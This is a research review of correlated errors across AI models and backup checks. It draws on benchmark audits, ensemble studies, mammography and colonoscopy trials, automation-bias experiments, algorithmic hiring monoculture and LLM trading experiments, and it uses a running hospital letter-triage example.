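Most of the ten science questions made no sense without their options. The remaining MMLU-Pro question may be faulty too, since independent raters judged it ambiguous. The best single model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 83.6% to 98.8%. This is far more than 17 questions can explain, so the marking errors presumably affected other questions as well. They may also have affected the June results on routing.

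Faulty marking looks like common-mode failure because a flaw in the test makes every model fail the same questions. If 5% of the entries in a key are impossible to match, adding models never brings the co-failure rate below 5%. No statistic based on the marks can distinguish this from a real blind spot, so somebody has to read the questions, which is quick when there are only 17. OpenAI has audited SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, for similar flaws by reviewing the models' attempts and records of their failures.

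Our hospital could make the same mistake. If all its models mark a letter "soon" and it is filed as "urgent", the doctor who first sorted it may have been wrong. But rechecking only the letters that every model missed would bias the audit in the models' favour, because it would never uncover a letter that the doctor and the models all got wrong. The hospital should also recheck a random sample of the other letters.

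Finding no co-failures in 330 questions is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.9%, or three to four of the hospital's 400 letters a day. A co-failure here required all 67 models to fail on the same question. Adding a model can lower the co-failure rate but cannot raise it, so a hospital with two models should expect a higher rate.

### How the baseline changes the finding

Even with an error-free answer key, the amount of excess agreement depends on how often a researcher expects models that aren't alike to agree. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) re-examined data from the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used, with a baseline that also accounted for each question's difficulty. (Garg worked on both studies.)

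As in Eckhardt and Lee's theory, models that find the same questions hard fail together more often than their accuracy alone predicts. For example, if two models are each right on 95% of an easy half of the questions and 45% of a hard half, and err independently within each half, they are both right or both wrong on 70.5% of all questions. Their overall accuracy of 70% would predict only 58%.

Jo and colleagues used item response theory, a method that exam designers use to estimate candidates' ability and questions' difficulty together. The probability that model j is right on item i is

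Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

where θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, aᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the total into a probability. They treated each answer option as a separate item, which also allows for tempting wrong answers. Any correlation that remained in the models' errors counted as monoculture.

Most of the excess agreement on HELM disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. On Hugging Face it only shrank. The models on Hugging Face formed two clusters that corresponded more closely to who had developed them than to which subjects they were good at, so Jo and colleagues conclude that this leaderboard does show some monoculture.

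The result also depends on which models a study includes. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed unrelated, because the method treated every question that they all missed as hard. The similarity among OpenAI's models became visible as Jo and colleagues added other companies' models, some of which could answer those questions. The same happened with 40 models of one type that predicted people's incomes. The method can therefore miss a monoculture when all the models in a study are alike, and Jo and colleagues could not determine whether this happens with HELM as a whole.

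Jo and colleagues prove that for any pattern of joint errors, some baseline makes the models' errors independent. One such baseline gives each combination of right and wrong results its own hidden type of question. Two models need four types: both right, both wrong, only the first right, and only the second right. Within a type, each model's result is certain, so knowing one model's result adds no information about the other's. Jo and colleagues therefore recommend choosing baselines on theoretical grounds, reporting results for several of them and investigating any differences.

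A lower estimate of monoculture does not make a hospital's backup safer. If two models miss the same urgent letter because it is hard, the patient waits just as long as if they missed it because the models are similar. The baseline matters more for choosing a remedy. If a letter is hard for every available model, buying a different model won't help, but asking the family doctor for more information might.

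### Whether stronger models err more alike

Kim et al. and Goel et al. both found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Jo et al.'s results cast doubt on how much of this similarity is real convergence, and Chen found almost no questions that every recent model gets wrong. Differences in tasks, measures or model generations might explain the disagreement.

Tasks explain only part of it. Kim and colleagues found the pattern in both multiple-choice questions and résumé ratings, though it was much stronger on HELM than on Hugging Face. Chen at first reported that models fail together on open-ended questions but not on multiple-choice ones, but that difference disappeared with the audit. On the 54 science questions that made sense in both formats, the models never all failed the same question in either format, although they would all have failed four of the open-ended versions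 if all five AI judges had needed to accept an answer.

The choice of measure explains more. Kim and colleagues' rate covers only questions that both models get wrong, so it can rise even as shared mistakes become rarer. Suppose two average models are both wrong on 15% of questions and give the same wrong answer to 60% of those, so they share a mistake on 9% of all questions. If two better models are both wrong on 6% and agree on 74% of those, they share a mistake on 4.4%. The better models' errors are more alike, but a hospital that compares the two models' answers would miss about half as many mistakes.

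Errors in the answer key can also create the pattern. Suppose two weak models both miss 200 of 1,000 questions and two strong models both miss 20, and that each pair gives the same wrong answer on half of the questions it misses. Now add 20 questions on which all four models give the correct answer but are marked wrong because of an error in the key. The weak models then seem to agree on 120 of 220 errors, or 55%, and the strong models on 30 of 40, or 75%. Stronger models make fewer real errors, so errors in the key make up a larger share of their apparent errors. Chen's audit shows that such errors can survive in a well-known benchmark, but it doesn't show that they created the pattern on HELM.

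Differences between model generations could explain the results, but these studies can't test that. The newest models in Kim and colleagues' résumé test date from 2024, while Chen's set includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. But Chen's 67 models range from the most capable to small and cheap ones, and the co-failure rate measures something different from agreement between pairs. A fair test would apply one measure and one audited answer key to both generations. Until someone does this, the evidence supports only the claim that, on multiple-choice tests, more accurate models share a larger fraction of the errors they still make, partly because the remaining questions are hard for all of them.

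### Choosing models that complement each other

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) proves that, for yes-or-no questions, a buyer of three models should choose the three most accurate if their errors are independent. It also shows why this rule fails when errors are correlated. In one example, a medical question about nerve cells, four models from different companies got the right answer because three of them outvoted the one that was wrong. A group made up almost entirely of GPT models got it wrong, even though its average accuracy overall was 81%, compared with 72% for the mixed group.

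They also calculate how well an unlimited number of models could do. In their model, each question has a difficulty that affects every model, and each model adds its own random variation. With enough models the random variation averages out, but the shared difficulty remains. If every model has accuracy α and every pair has correlation ρ in this underlying scale, the error rate can't fall below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1−α) / √ρ)

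where Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ. For models that are right 80% of the time, the floor is about 5% at a correlation of 0.25, 12% at 0.5 and 17% at 0.8. At the highest of these correlations, endless extra models would remove only three of the 20 percentage points of error.

Turkmen and colleagues build a group of models by repeatedly adding the one that provides the most new information about the right answer. On medical exam questions, general knowledge questions and film reviews, these groups consistently beat groups of the same size made up of the most accurate models.

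*Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (Ali, 2026) examines when adding a weaker model B to a stronger model A helps. B can rescue answers that A gets wrong but can also damage answers that A gets right. Suppose A is right on 85 of 100 letters and B on 80. If B is right on eight letters that A misses, A must be right on 13 that B misses, because A is right on five more letters overall. There are always more answers to damage than to rescue, so a vote helps only if its rescue rate is higher than its damage rate. If it rescues six of the eight and damages three of the 13, accuracy rises by three points.

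Ali makes this possible by asking each model the same question many times and giving A's answers more weight. When A is uncertain, its answers are divided and a consistent B can outvote it, but B can't outvote A when A is consistent.

Ali tested ten models on two science benchmarks and a set of computer forensics tasks. The ordinary correlation between two models' results explained at most 9% of the variation in how much a vote helped. One reason is that unequal accuracy limits the correlation. If one model is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, the correlation can't exceed 0.41, so 0.3 is nearly three-quarters of the maximum. After Ali divided each correlation by its maximum, it explained 67% of the variation on the larger science benchmark. A formula that combined this adjusted correlation with the models' accuracy, fitted on that benchmark alone, also predicted which pairs would gain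 most on the other tests. The rank correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.51 for the other science benchmark and 0.84 for forensics.

Combining different models improves accuracy only modestly, and a badly chosen mixture can reduce it. In Chen's June results, a majority vote among three of 15 models was on average ten points less accurate than the best of the three on a hard benchmark, and two points less accurate on an easier mix of questions. Mixing models of similar accuracy worked better, beating repeated answers from the best single model by 2.7 points on average and by one to five points in each of 60 splits of the data. On MATH-500 the advantage was two points, which could have been due to chance.

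A hospital could make this choice using one day's 400 letters. Doctors would agree on the right category for each letter, and every candidate model (perhaps shortlisted by compression distance) would sort them all. The managers would then count how many of the current model's errors each candidate corrects and how many new ones it would introduce. But ten models form 45 possible pairs, and some of the best pair's lead on one set of letters will be due to luck. The hospital should test the chosen pair again on letters not used to choose it.

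## Trials of people as a second check or a fallback

A person and a language model sort letters in very different ways, so a clerk should be less likely than a second model to share the first model's mistakes. But working alongside a machine changes how people work. A clerk who checks the model's marks protects patients only by disagreeing when the model is wrong, and a clerk who takes over in an outage must still be able to sort letters unaided. Researchers have tested people in both roles, mostly in medicine.

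### AI in place of a second radiologist

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether AI support could replace most of the second readings. Its final results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard screening. They excluded 19 from the analysis, which left 53,043 in the AI-supported group and 52,872 in the standard group, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

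The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could use the AI's findings as they read. This cut the reading workload by 44%, according to an expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. If workload means the number of readings, about seven in eight examinations had only one reader.

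The first row of the table comes from the position paper and the others from epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026). Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening.

| Result | AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found by screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
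| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI support was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This met the trial's aim of showing that AI support wasn't worse by more than a set margin. The result doesn't establish the 12% reduction reported in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, since the true rate could also be up to 18% higher. AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but lowered interval cancers by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may still help, though some might never have done harm.

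### One error across a whole programme

A radiologist who tends to overlook a certain kind of tumour puts at risk only the women whose images they read, but an AI with the same weakness affects every woman in the programme, most of whom no longer have a second reader. MASAI can't show how much harm this could do, because it randomised women rather than programmes and used one version of one AI product. The results already reflect any weakness in that version, but a tendency to miss a rare tumour would hardly change the totals. The results wouldn't reflect a fault that appeared after the trial, for instance through an update or a new X-ray machine.

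Two other studies suggest that such changes are realistic. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past mammograms from England's health service and found that it detected more cancers than the first human reader. When the researchers then ran it at 12 sites without letting it influence care, the new images differed enough from the old ones that they had to reset its thresholds. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one. The older version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, the update alone would halve the number of these cancers that only one radiologist reads, while a faulty update could double it.

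In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, the AI scored 69 of 949 screen-detected cancers below 10. For 21 of those 69, only one of the two radiologists had picked out the cancer. If one radiologist from each pair, chosen at random, had read alone, they would have missed about ten or eleven of the 21, or 1.1% of all screen-detected cancers. This assumes the radiologist would read as carefully as before despite knowing that the AI gave a low score.

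An AI can also add a check without replacing an existing one. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the examination went to a joint discussion even when both radiologists had found nothing suspicious. This arrangement doesn't reduce the number of readings by radiologists, but a mistake by the AI can't influence either radiologist's first judgement.

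### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system's suggestions too much and discount evidence against them. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the system didn't prompt them. At our hospital, a clerk who accepts a wrong "routine" mark on a letter about sudden loss of vision makes an error of commission.

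*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that measured the effect in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

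The physicians' leading diagnosis was wrong in 9.5% of cases with unaltered advice and in 23.9% when half the advice contained errors. The second figure is an average over cases with good and bad advice. If the physicians given some bad advice did as well as the other group on their three cases with good advice, their leading diagnosis was wrong in about 38% of the cases with bad advice, four times the rate in the group with unaltered advice.

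Automation bias may not explain the whole difference. No group worked without AI, so some physicians may have gone wrong on hard cases because they lacked the correct advice that helped the others. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation that compared 223 health professionals' accuracy with and without AI advice. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy significantly below their unaided level. Real advice is wrong less than half the time, which makes the total harm smaller but may also make people less watchful.

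The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that experts were less likely to follow incorrect AI advice. Explanations are a less reliable safeguard than expertise, since *Cognitive reshaping* reports that they sometimes increase trust in a wrong answer. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that a warning reduced how much people adopted an AI's errors, but its participants were 175 students who classified images for an invented disease.

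The hospital could instead have clerks sort each letter before they see the model's mark. Suppose the model wrongly marks four urgent letters a day as routine. A clerk who catches 90% of these when reading independently misses about one every two or three days. If seeing the mark lowers the catch rate to 60%, the clerk misses an average of more than one a day. Independent reading takes longer, so a hospital with few clerks might reserve it for letters the fixed rules pick out, plus a random sample of the rest. Another model could check the letters faster, but AI judges tend to favour models similar to themselves.

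### Detection after doctors got used to AI

A person who takes over from an AI needs skills that the AI may have made less necessary. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors in Poland who had begun to use an AI that marks possible polyps on the screen during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The doctors still did some examinations without the AI. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, they found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before the AI was introduced, and in 145 of 648 examinations without the AI (22.4%) afterwards.

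Chance alone would rarely produce a fall of six percentage points. A simple 95% interval runs from about 1.6 to 10.5 points, though it ignores differences between individual doctors. The larger problem is that the study was observational. It did not randomize which examinations went without AI, so the later patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, for example if doctors kept the AI for patients at higher risk. Other changes at the clinics over the same period could also have contributed.

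A later trial in Norway didn't find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The table shows the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

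| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After the AI was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting point once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients. Six of the 13 doctors did worse than at the start, five did better and two stayed about the same.

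The trial is weak evidence against a loss of skill among experienced doctors. The 95% confidence interval for that group includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which is almost as large as the Polish one. The AI also made no measurable difference to these doctors while they had it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they did the unaided examinations, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Any loss may therefore fade once people work unaided again. This is only partly reassuring for a hospital, because when an outage begins, its staff will have used the AI the day before, much like the Polish doctors. The Norwegian doctors each aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies after the AI was removed, so a dip in the first few would hardly show in their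 averages.

There is also some evidence against lasting harm, but it has weaknesses too. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline over three years, although the doctors were also gaining experience. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI had better results in later colonoscopies, but it included only six doctors.

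### Drills and periodic manual work

Organisations often try to preserve a skill by having people do some of the work by hand. If the Polish doctors' skill really fell, this isn't always enough, because they had never stopped doing unaided examinations. A hospital that has its clerks sort some letters each week should therefore also measure how well they sort them.

The hospital needs about 200 urgent letters before the change and 200 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80% in the share of urgent letters that clerks recognise. If clerks sort 20 letters a day unaided and a tenth of them are urgent, collecting each set of 200 takes 100 working days. Mixing in old urgent letters that doctors have already sorted would shorten this considerably.

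A drill can also reveal problems that a sample of letters can't, such as a shortage of staff. American nuclear plants hold drills in which mock attackers try to get past the guards. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Security*, each plant had a drill about every eight years before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and about every three years afterwards. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) considers the drills very valuable for finding weaknesses, but notes that the guards know when one is taking place. A hospital could switch its model off without warning on a quiet morning, with a doctor ready to read anything the clerks find difficult.

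### How more guards can give less security

After the attacks of 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that extra guards could make the sites less secure, and described three ways this could happen. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces much of his argument.

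An extra component can add a new shared cause of failure. Sagan's example is an aircraft engine that catches fire and destroys the others, which he assumes happens in 40% of engine failures. If each engine fails on 1% of flights, a deliberately high figure, and one working engine is enough to fly, an aircraft crashes on 1% of flights with one engine, 0.80% with two and 1.20% with three. Unlike in the beta-factor calculation, extra copies can do harm here, because each engine is another possible source of fire. Among guards, the equivalent is an insider who helps the attackers. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites.

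People may also do less because they expect others to do the work, which Sagan calls social shirking. In *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle*, Carroll (2004) describes two pilots who were each supposed to identify a pair of helicopters. The second couldn't see them clearly and reported only that there were two, and each pilot assumed that the other had identified them. A clerk and a doctor could make the same mistake if the clerk knows that the doctor will look at the letter later and the doctor knows that the clerk has already checked it.

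Finally, people may take greater risks because they have a backup. Sagan interprets the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* this way. Two rubber rings sealed a joint in its booster rocket, and engineers worried that cold weather would stop the first from sealing in time. Managers at the booster's manufacturer dropped their support for a delay after a NASA official reminded them of the second ring, but the cold stiffened both rings. Others blame pressure to launch or a gradual acceptance of risk, and the facts fit more than one explanation.

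A screening programme could take a similar risk by letting radiologists go after AI had cut readings by 44%. If the AI then failed, a return to double reading would require 79% more readings than the remaining staff had been doing (1/0.56 ≈ 1.79).

### How far good design can limit these effects

Critics accepted that these effects exist but questioned their size. Yellman (2006) argued in *Redundancy in Designs* that Sagan had overemphasised the pitfalls. Bunn showed how much the result for shirking depends on the assumptions. In Sagan's example, a lone guard stops an attack 75% of the time, and each added guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn instead multiplied everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 for each added guard. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds.

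| Guards | Minus 15 points each time | Times 0.85 | Times 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn finds multiplication more plausible, since many site operators employ large guard forces and evidently don't think six guards are useless. But neither he nor Sagan had data on the true rate of decline. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, simulated all three effects and found that insiders could make extra guards counterproductive, and that shirking made matters worse. Greater risk-taking alone didn't make extra guards counterproductive, but it left less margin for the other failures. These results also depend on how strong Ghaffarzadegan assumed each effect to be.

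Extra people can also allow a better design. Bunn points out that a larger force has enough guards for a two-person rule, under which nobody is ever alone where one insider could cause a catastrophe. A hospital could use the same rule for changes to the model's instructions, since one bad change would affect every letter. To limit shirking, it could have each checker record a decision before seeing anyone else's. It could also keep enough trained clerks to cover an outage, however well the model performs.

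Bunn's answer to the missing data was to use drills to measure how performance changes with the number of guards. The hospital can do this more cheaply by adding old urgent letters, falsely marked "routine", to the pile. It can then count how many one clerk catches, and how many two clerks catch when each knows about the other. If two catch hardly more than one, the second clerk would be more useful sorting letters that nobody else has read.

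## Studies of many organisations using the same decision system

The backups discussed so far belong to one organisation, but people also have backups outside it. Someone rejected by one employer can apply to another, and a patient can try a second hospital. That protection weakens if every employer or hospital uses the same system.

Suppose 1,000 good applicants each apply to three employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 10% of them, for a total of 300 wrong rejections. If the employers' errors are independent, those rejections are spread over 271 people, and only one person is rejected by all three. If the employers share one system that always gives the same answer, all three reject the same 100 people. An employer that checks only its own error rate can't tell the two cases apart.

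This arithmetic assumes that every employer applies the same pass mark. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), a philosophical paper, argues that monoculture may not make exclusion more likely, because different firms attract different applicants. If firms hire whoever ranks highest in their own pool, someone who comes fifth at a popular firm may come first at a less popular one, even when both use the same ranking. This objection is weaker when a system compares applicants with a fixed pass mark.

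### How a better ranking can lead to worse hires

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared system can also harm the firms that use it. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can have its own manager rank the candidates or use an algorithm's ranking. The algorithm is more accurate than either manager but gives both firms the same ranking, while the managers make independent errors. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

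In a simplified case, one candidate is outstanding and the others are equally ordinary. A manager ranks the outstanding candidate first 70% of the time, and the algorithm does so 85% of the time. Otherwise, both rank that candidate last. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate.

| | Rival uses its manager | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its manager | 45.5% | 40.3% |
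| Firm uses the algorithm | 55.3% | 42.5% |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both firms adopt it. Each then has a 42.5% chance of hiring the outstanding candidate, compared with 45.5% if both had kept their managers. Two managers both overlook the candidate only 9% of the time, but the algorithm does so 15% of the time, and both firms then miss the candidate. In this case, both firms end up worse off only if the algorithm's success rate is between about 82% and 91%. Below that range, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm would rather keep its manager. Above it, both firms have a better chance with the shared algorithm than with two managers.

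Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such a range exists for managers of any accuracy, provided that two conditions hold:

- When two independent rankings put different people first, the person in first place on either ranking is better on average than the person in second place. The firm that chooses second then gains more from a fresh ranking than from the runner-up on a shared one.
- The firm that chooses second does better when its rival's ranking is less accurate, because the rival is then more likely to leave a good candidate behind.

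Some standard models of ranking do not meet the first condition. In the Plackett-Luce model, a new random draw that favours better candidates fills each place on the list. The second firm then does as well by taking the next candidate on a shared list as by using a separate ranking, so sharing does no harm. In another case, with 15 candidates and a different pattern of errors, the second firm does better with its rival's ranking than with an equally accurate one of its own.

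The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's numerical examples are small. With two firms and three candidates, the total value of the people hired falls by about 4%. With three firms and four candidates, the average value per firm falls from 0.552 to 0.551. But they can also construct cases in which a total gain becomes a total loss, because a bad hire can cost a firm more than the person produces. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that there is no grave risk to overall welfare there. Real managers may share prejudices, which would make separate rankings less valuable than the model assumes. These totals include only the firms' gains, so they leave out the harm to an applicant whom every firm rejects.

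### Early tests of shared components

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) tested whether systems built from shared components fail the same people. Sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike, but sharing a base model gave mixed results. This may be because a shared base model does harm only if it has a weakness that matters for the task and survives each developer's adaptation.

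*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined systems that companies were already selling. According to Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023), the data covered nine commercial systems from 2020 to 2022, three each for text, images and speech. In every setting, the systems all failed or all succeeded on the same case more often than they would have if their errors were independent. When one system improved, it mostly helped people whom the other systems already classified correctly.

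They also compared three models and two dermatologists on 656 images of skin lesions. On darker skin, the models were all right or all wrong together more often than chance predicts. On light skin, this happened slightly less often than chance predicts. The dermatologists showed no such difference between skin tones. Their errors partly predicted the models' results, so some images were hard for both. Both studies tested products that are now out of date, so they show that the problem can arise but not how large it is among current models.

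### Four million job applications

The largest field study so far is *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). It uses records from one vendor, pymetrics, from December 2018 to December 2022, covering about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

Applicants to these employers play 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.5 means "do not recommend". On average, 41.8% of applications score below 0.5. Bommasani and colleagues count these as rejections, because a position attracts 2,404 applications on average and employers are unlikely to look at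 those that are not recommended.

In this study, systemic rejection means receiving a "do not recommend" for every position to which a person applied. This happened to 10% of people with four applications and 4% of people with ten. For comparison, the researchers calculated how often it would happen if a different, randomly chosen applicant had made each application. If every position rejected 41.8% of applicants, chance alone would produce four rejections out of four about 3% of the time, and ten out of ten about 0.02% of the time. The researchers used each position's actual rejection rate instead, and the observed rate of systemic rejection was higher than the calculated rate at every number of applications. The figure for ten applications is less certain because only 522 people applied that often, and about 21 of them were rejected everywhere.

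Employers shared 42 of the models, but hardly any of these people applied to two employers that used the same one. However, different models used the same input. Twelve of the games are the same for every position, and pymetrics stores an applicant's results and reuses them for 330 days. Someone who plays badly once is therefore assessed on the same results by every employer they apply to in that period.

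Bommasani and colleagues compared this with an experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The invented applicants were rejected by every company they applied to about as often as expected by chance. Among those with four applications, 28.9% were rejected by every company, compared with an expected 33.3%. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may be a distinctive feature of screening by a single vendor.

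The comparison can't establish that, because Kline and colleagues designed their applicants to be equally appealing, which gave employers little basis for agreeing on whom to reject. Real applicants differ, and ten careful employers might independently reject someone who suits none of the jobs. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants' quality, so they can't tell how many of the rejections were mistakes. Real people also tend to stop applying once they find a job, so those with ten applications probably include an unusually large number whom employers had already rejected.

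A simulation avoids this last problem. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant passed at least 52 of them, so the shared vendor didn't shut anyone in the sample out of the whole market. But it made some people's search much longer. When the researchers drew positions at random from those that people with overlapping choices had applied to, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the risk of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

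The study's results by racial group concern single positions, so they don't show whether any group faced systemic rejection more often. Under American guidelines, a selection process has adverse impact if it selects a group at less than four-fifths of the rate of the group with the highest selection rate and the gap is statistically significant.

| Group | Recommended, all positions together | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Group's applications that went to those positions |
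|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 10.6% | 25.9% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 56.8% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

Across all positions combined, the rate for Black applicants is 90% of the rate for white applicants, which passes the test. The failures appear only when each position is tested separately, because gaps in opposite directions can cancel out in the total. About 60% of applicants didn't state their race, and the analysis leaves out positions with fewer than 30 who did, so the true number of affected positions is probably higher. Adverse impact can lead to an investigation but doesn't by itself prove that an employer broke the law.

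The study covers one vendor's game-scoring systems, and systems that read résumés may behave differently. Bommasani and colleagues also couldn't see whom the employers interviewed or hired. In work that included a simulated labour market, Kim and colleagues found that accurate language models made similar errors in rating résumés, so using several vendors might not solve the problem.

### Whether AI traders follow the crowd

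A shared hiring system harms the people it rejects. When many traders in a financial market make the same decision, they can also move the price, and regulators have warned about this. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a US Federal Reserve staff working paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested one way this could happen, called herding, in which traders ignore their own information to follow other traders.

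Hansen and Lee's *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* used four language models to repeat an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals. An asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time, sees the earlier trades, and decides whether to buy or sell. In one version, the price adjusts fully to each trade, so it always pays to follow the signal. In the other, the price adjusts slowly, and it can pay to copy earlier traders. The human herding figures come from the paper's 2026 update.

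| Share of decisions | People, full adjustment | AI, full adjustment | People, slow adjustment | AI, slow adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the private signal | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Herded | 5% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Went against the crowd whatever the signal | 9% | 9% | 2% | 0% |

The models herded less than people did, but largely because most of them ignored the earlier trades. In one round where the price adjusted slowly, four traders had bought, one had sold and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet valued the asset at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, as if nobody had traded. Given the earlier trades, the asset was worth 96 after a good signal and 83 after a bad one, so buying was right in both cases.

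This reluctance to herd depends on the models' instructions. When Hansen and Lee told the models in which situations herding would be profitable, the models herded in 47% of decisions in the version with slow adjustment, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. A bank that tuned its models for profit might also make them herd more.

The result also doesn't extend to a market where many traders use one model. In the experiment, every trader had a separate signal. Suppose each signal is right 70% of the time. If 100 traders each follow their own signal, a majority will be wrong at the same time less than once in 10,000 times. If they all give the same news report to one model that is also right 70% of the time, all 100 will be wrong together 30% of the time. They aren't herding, since each follows the model's advice and ignores the other traders.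 Hansen and Lee say that they did not try to model a realistic market and that their work doesn't address model monoculture.

One further test shows why an average over several models can mislead. They changed the colours of the signals so that red meant good news and green meant bad. On average, the models then traded in the wrong direction in a quarter of decisions, but all these errors came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was wrong every time. If everyone in a market had relied on that model, every trader would have bought on bad news and sold on good. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest of the four models, handled the colours correctly. Developers have since replaced all four.

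Experiments with whole markets give mixed results. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a simulation in which AI traders that read the same misleading commentary mispriced an asset together. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents, mainly copies of one small Llama model, bet on the answers to 50 questions and tended to fail together on the hard ones. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* reports that ten such forecasters, after tuning to human preferences, are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. This implies a correlation of about 0.68 between their errors under the usual formula, n/(1 + (n−1)ρ).

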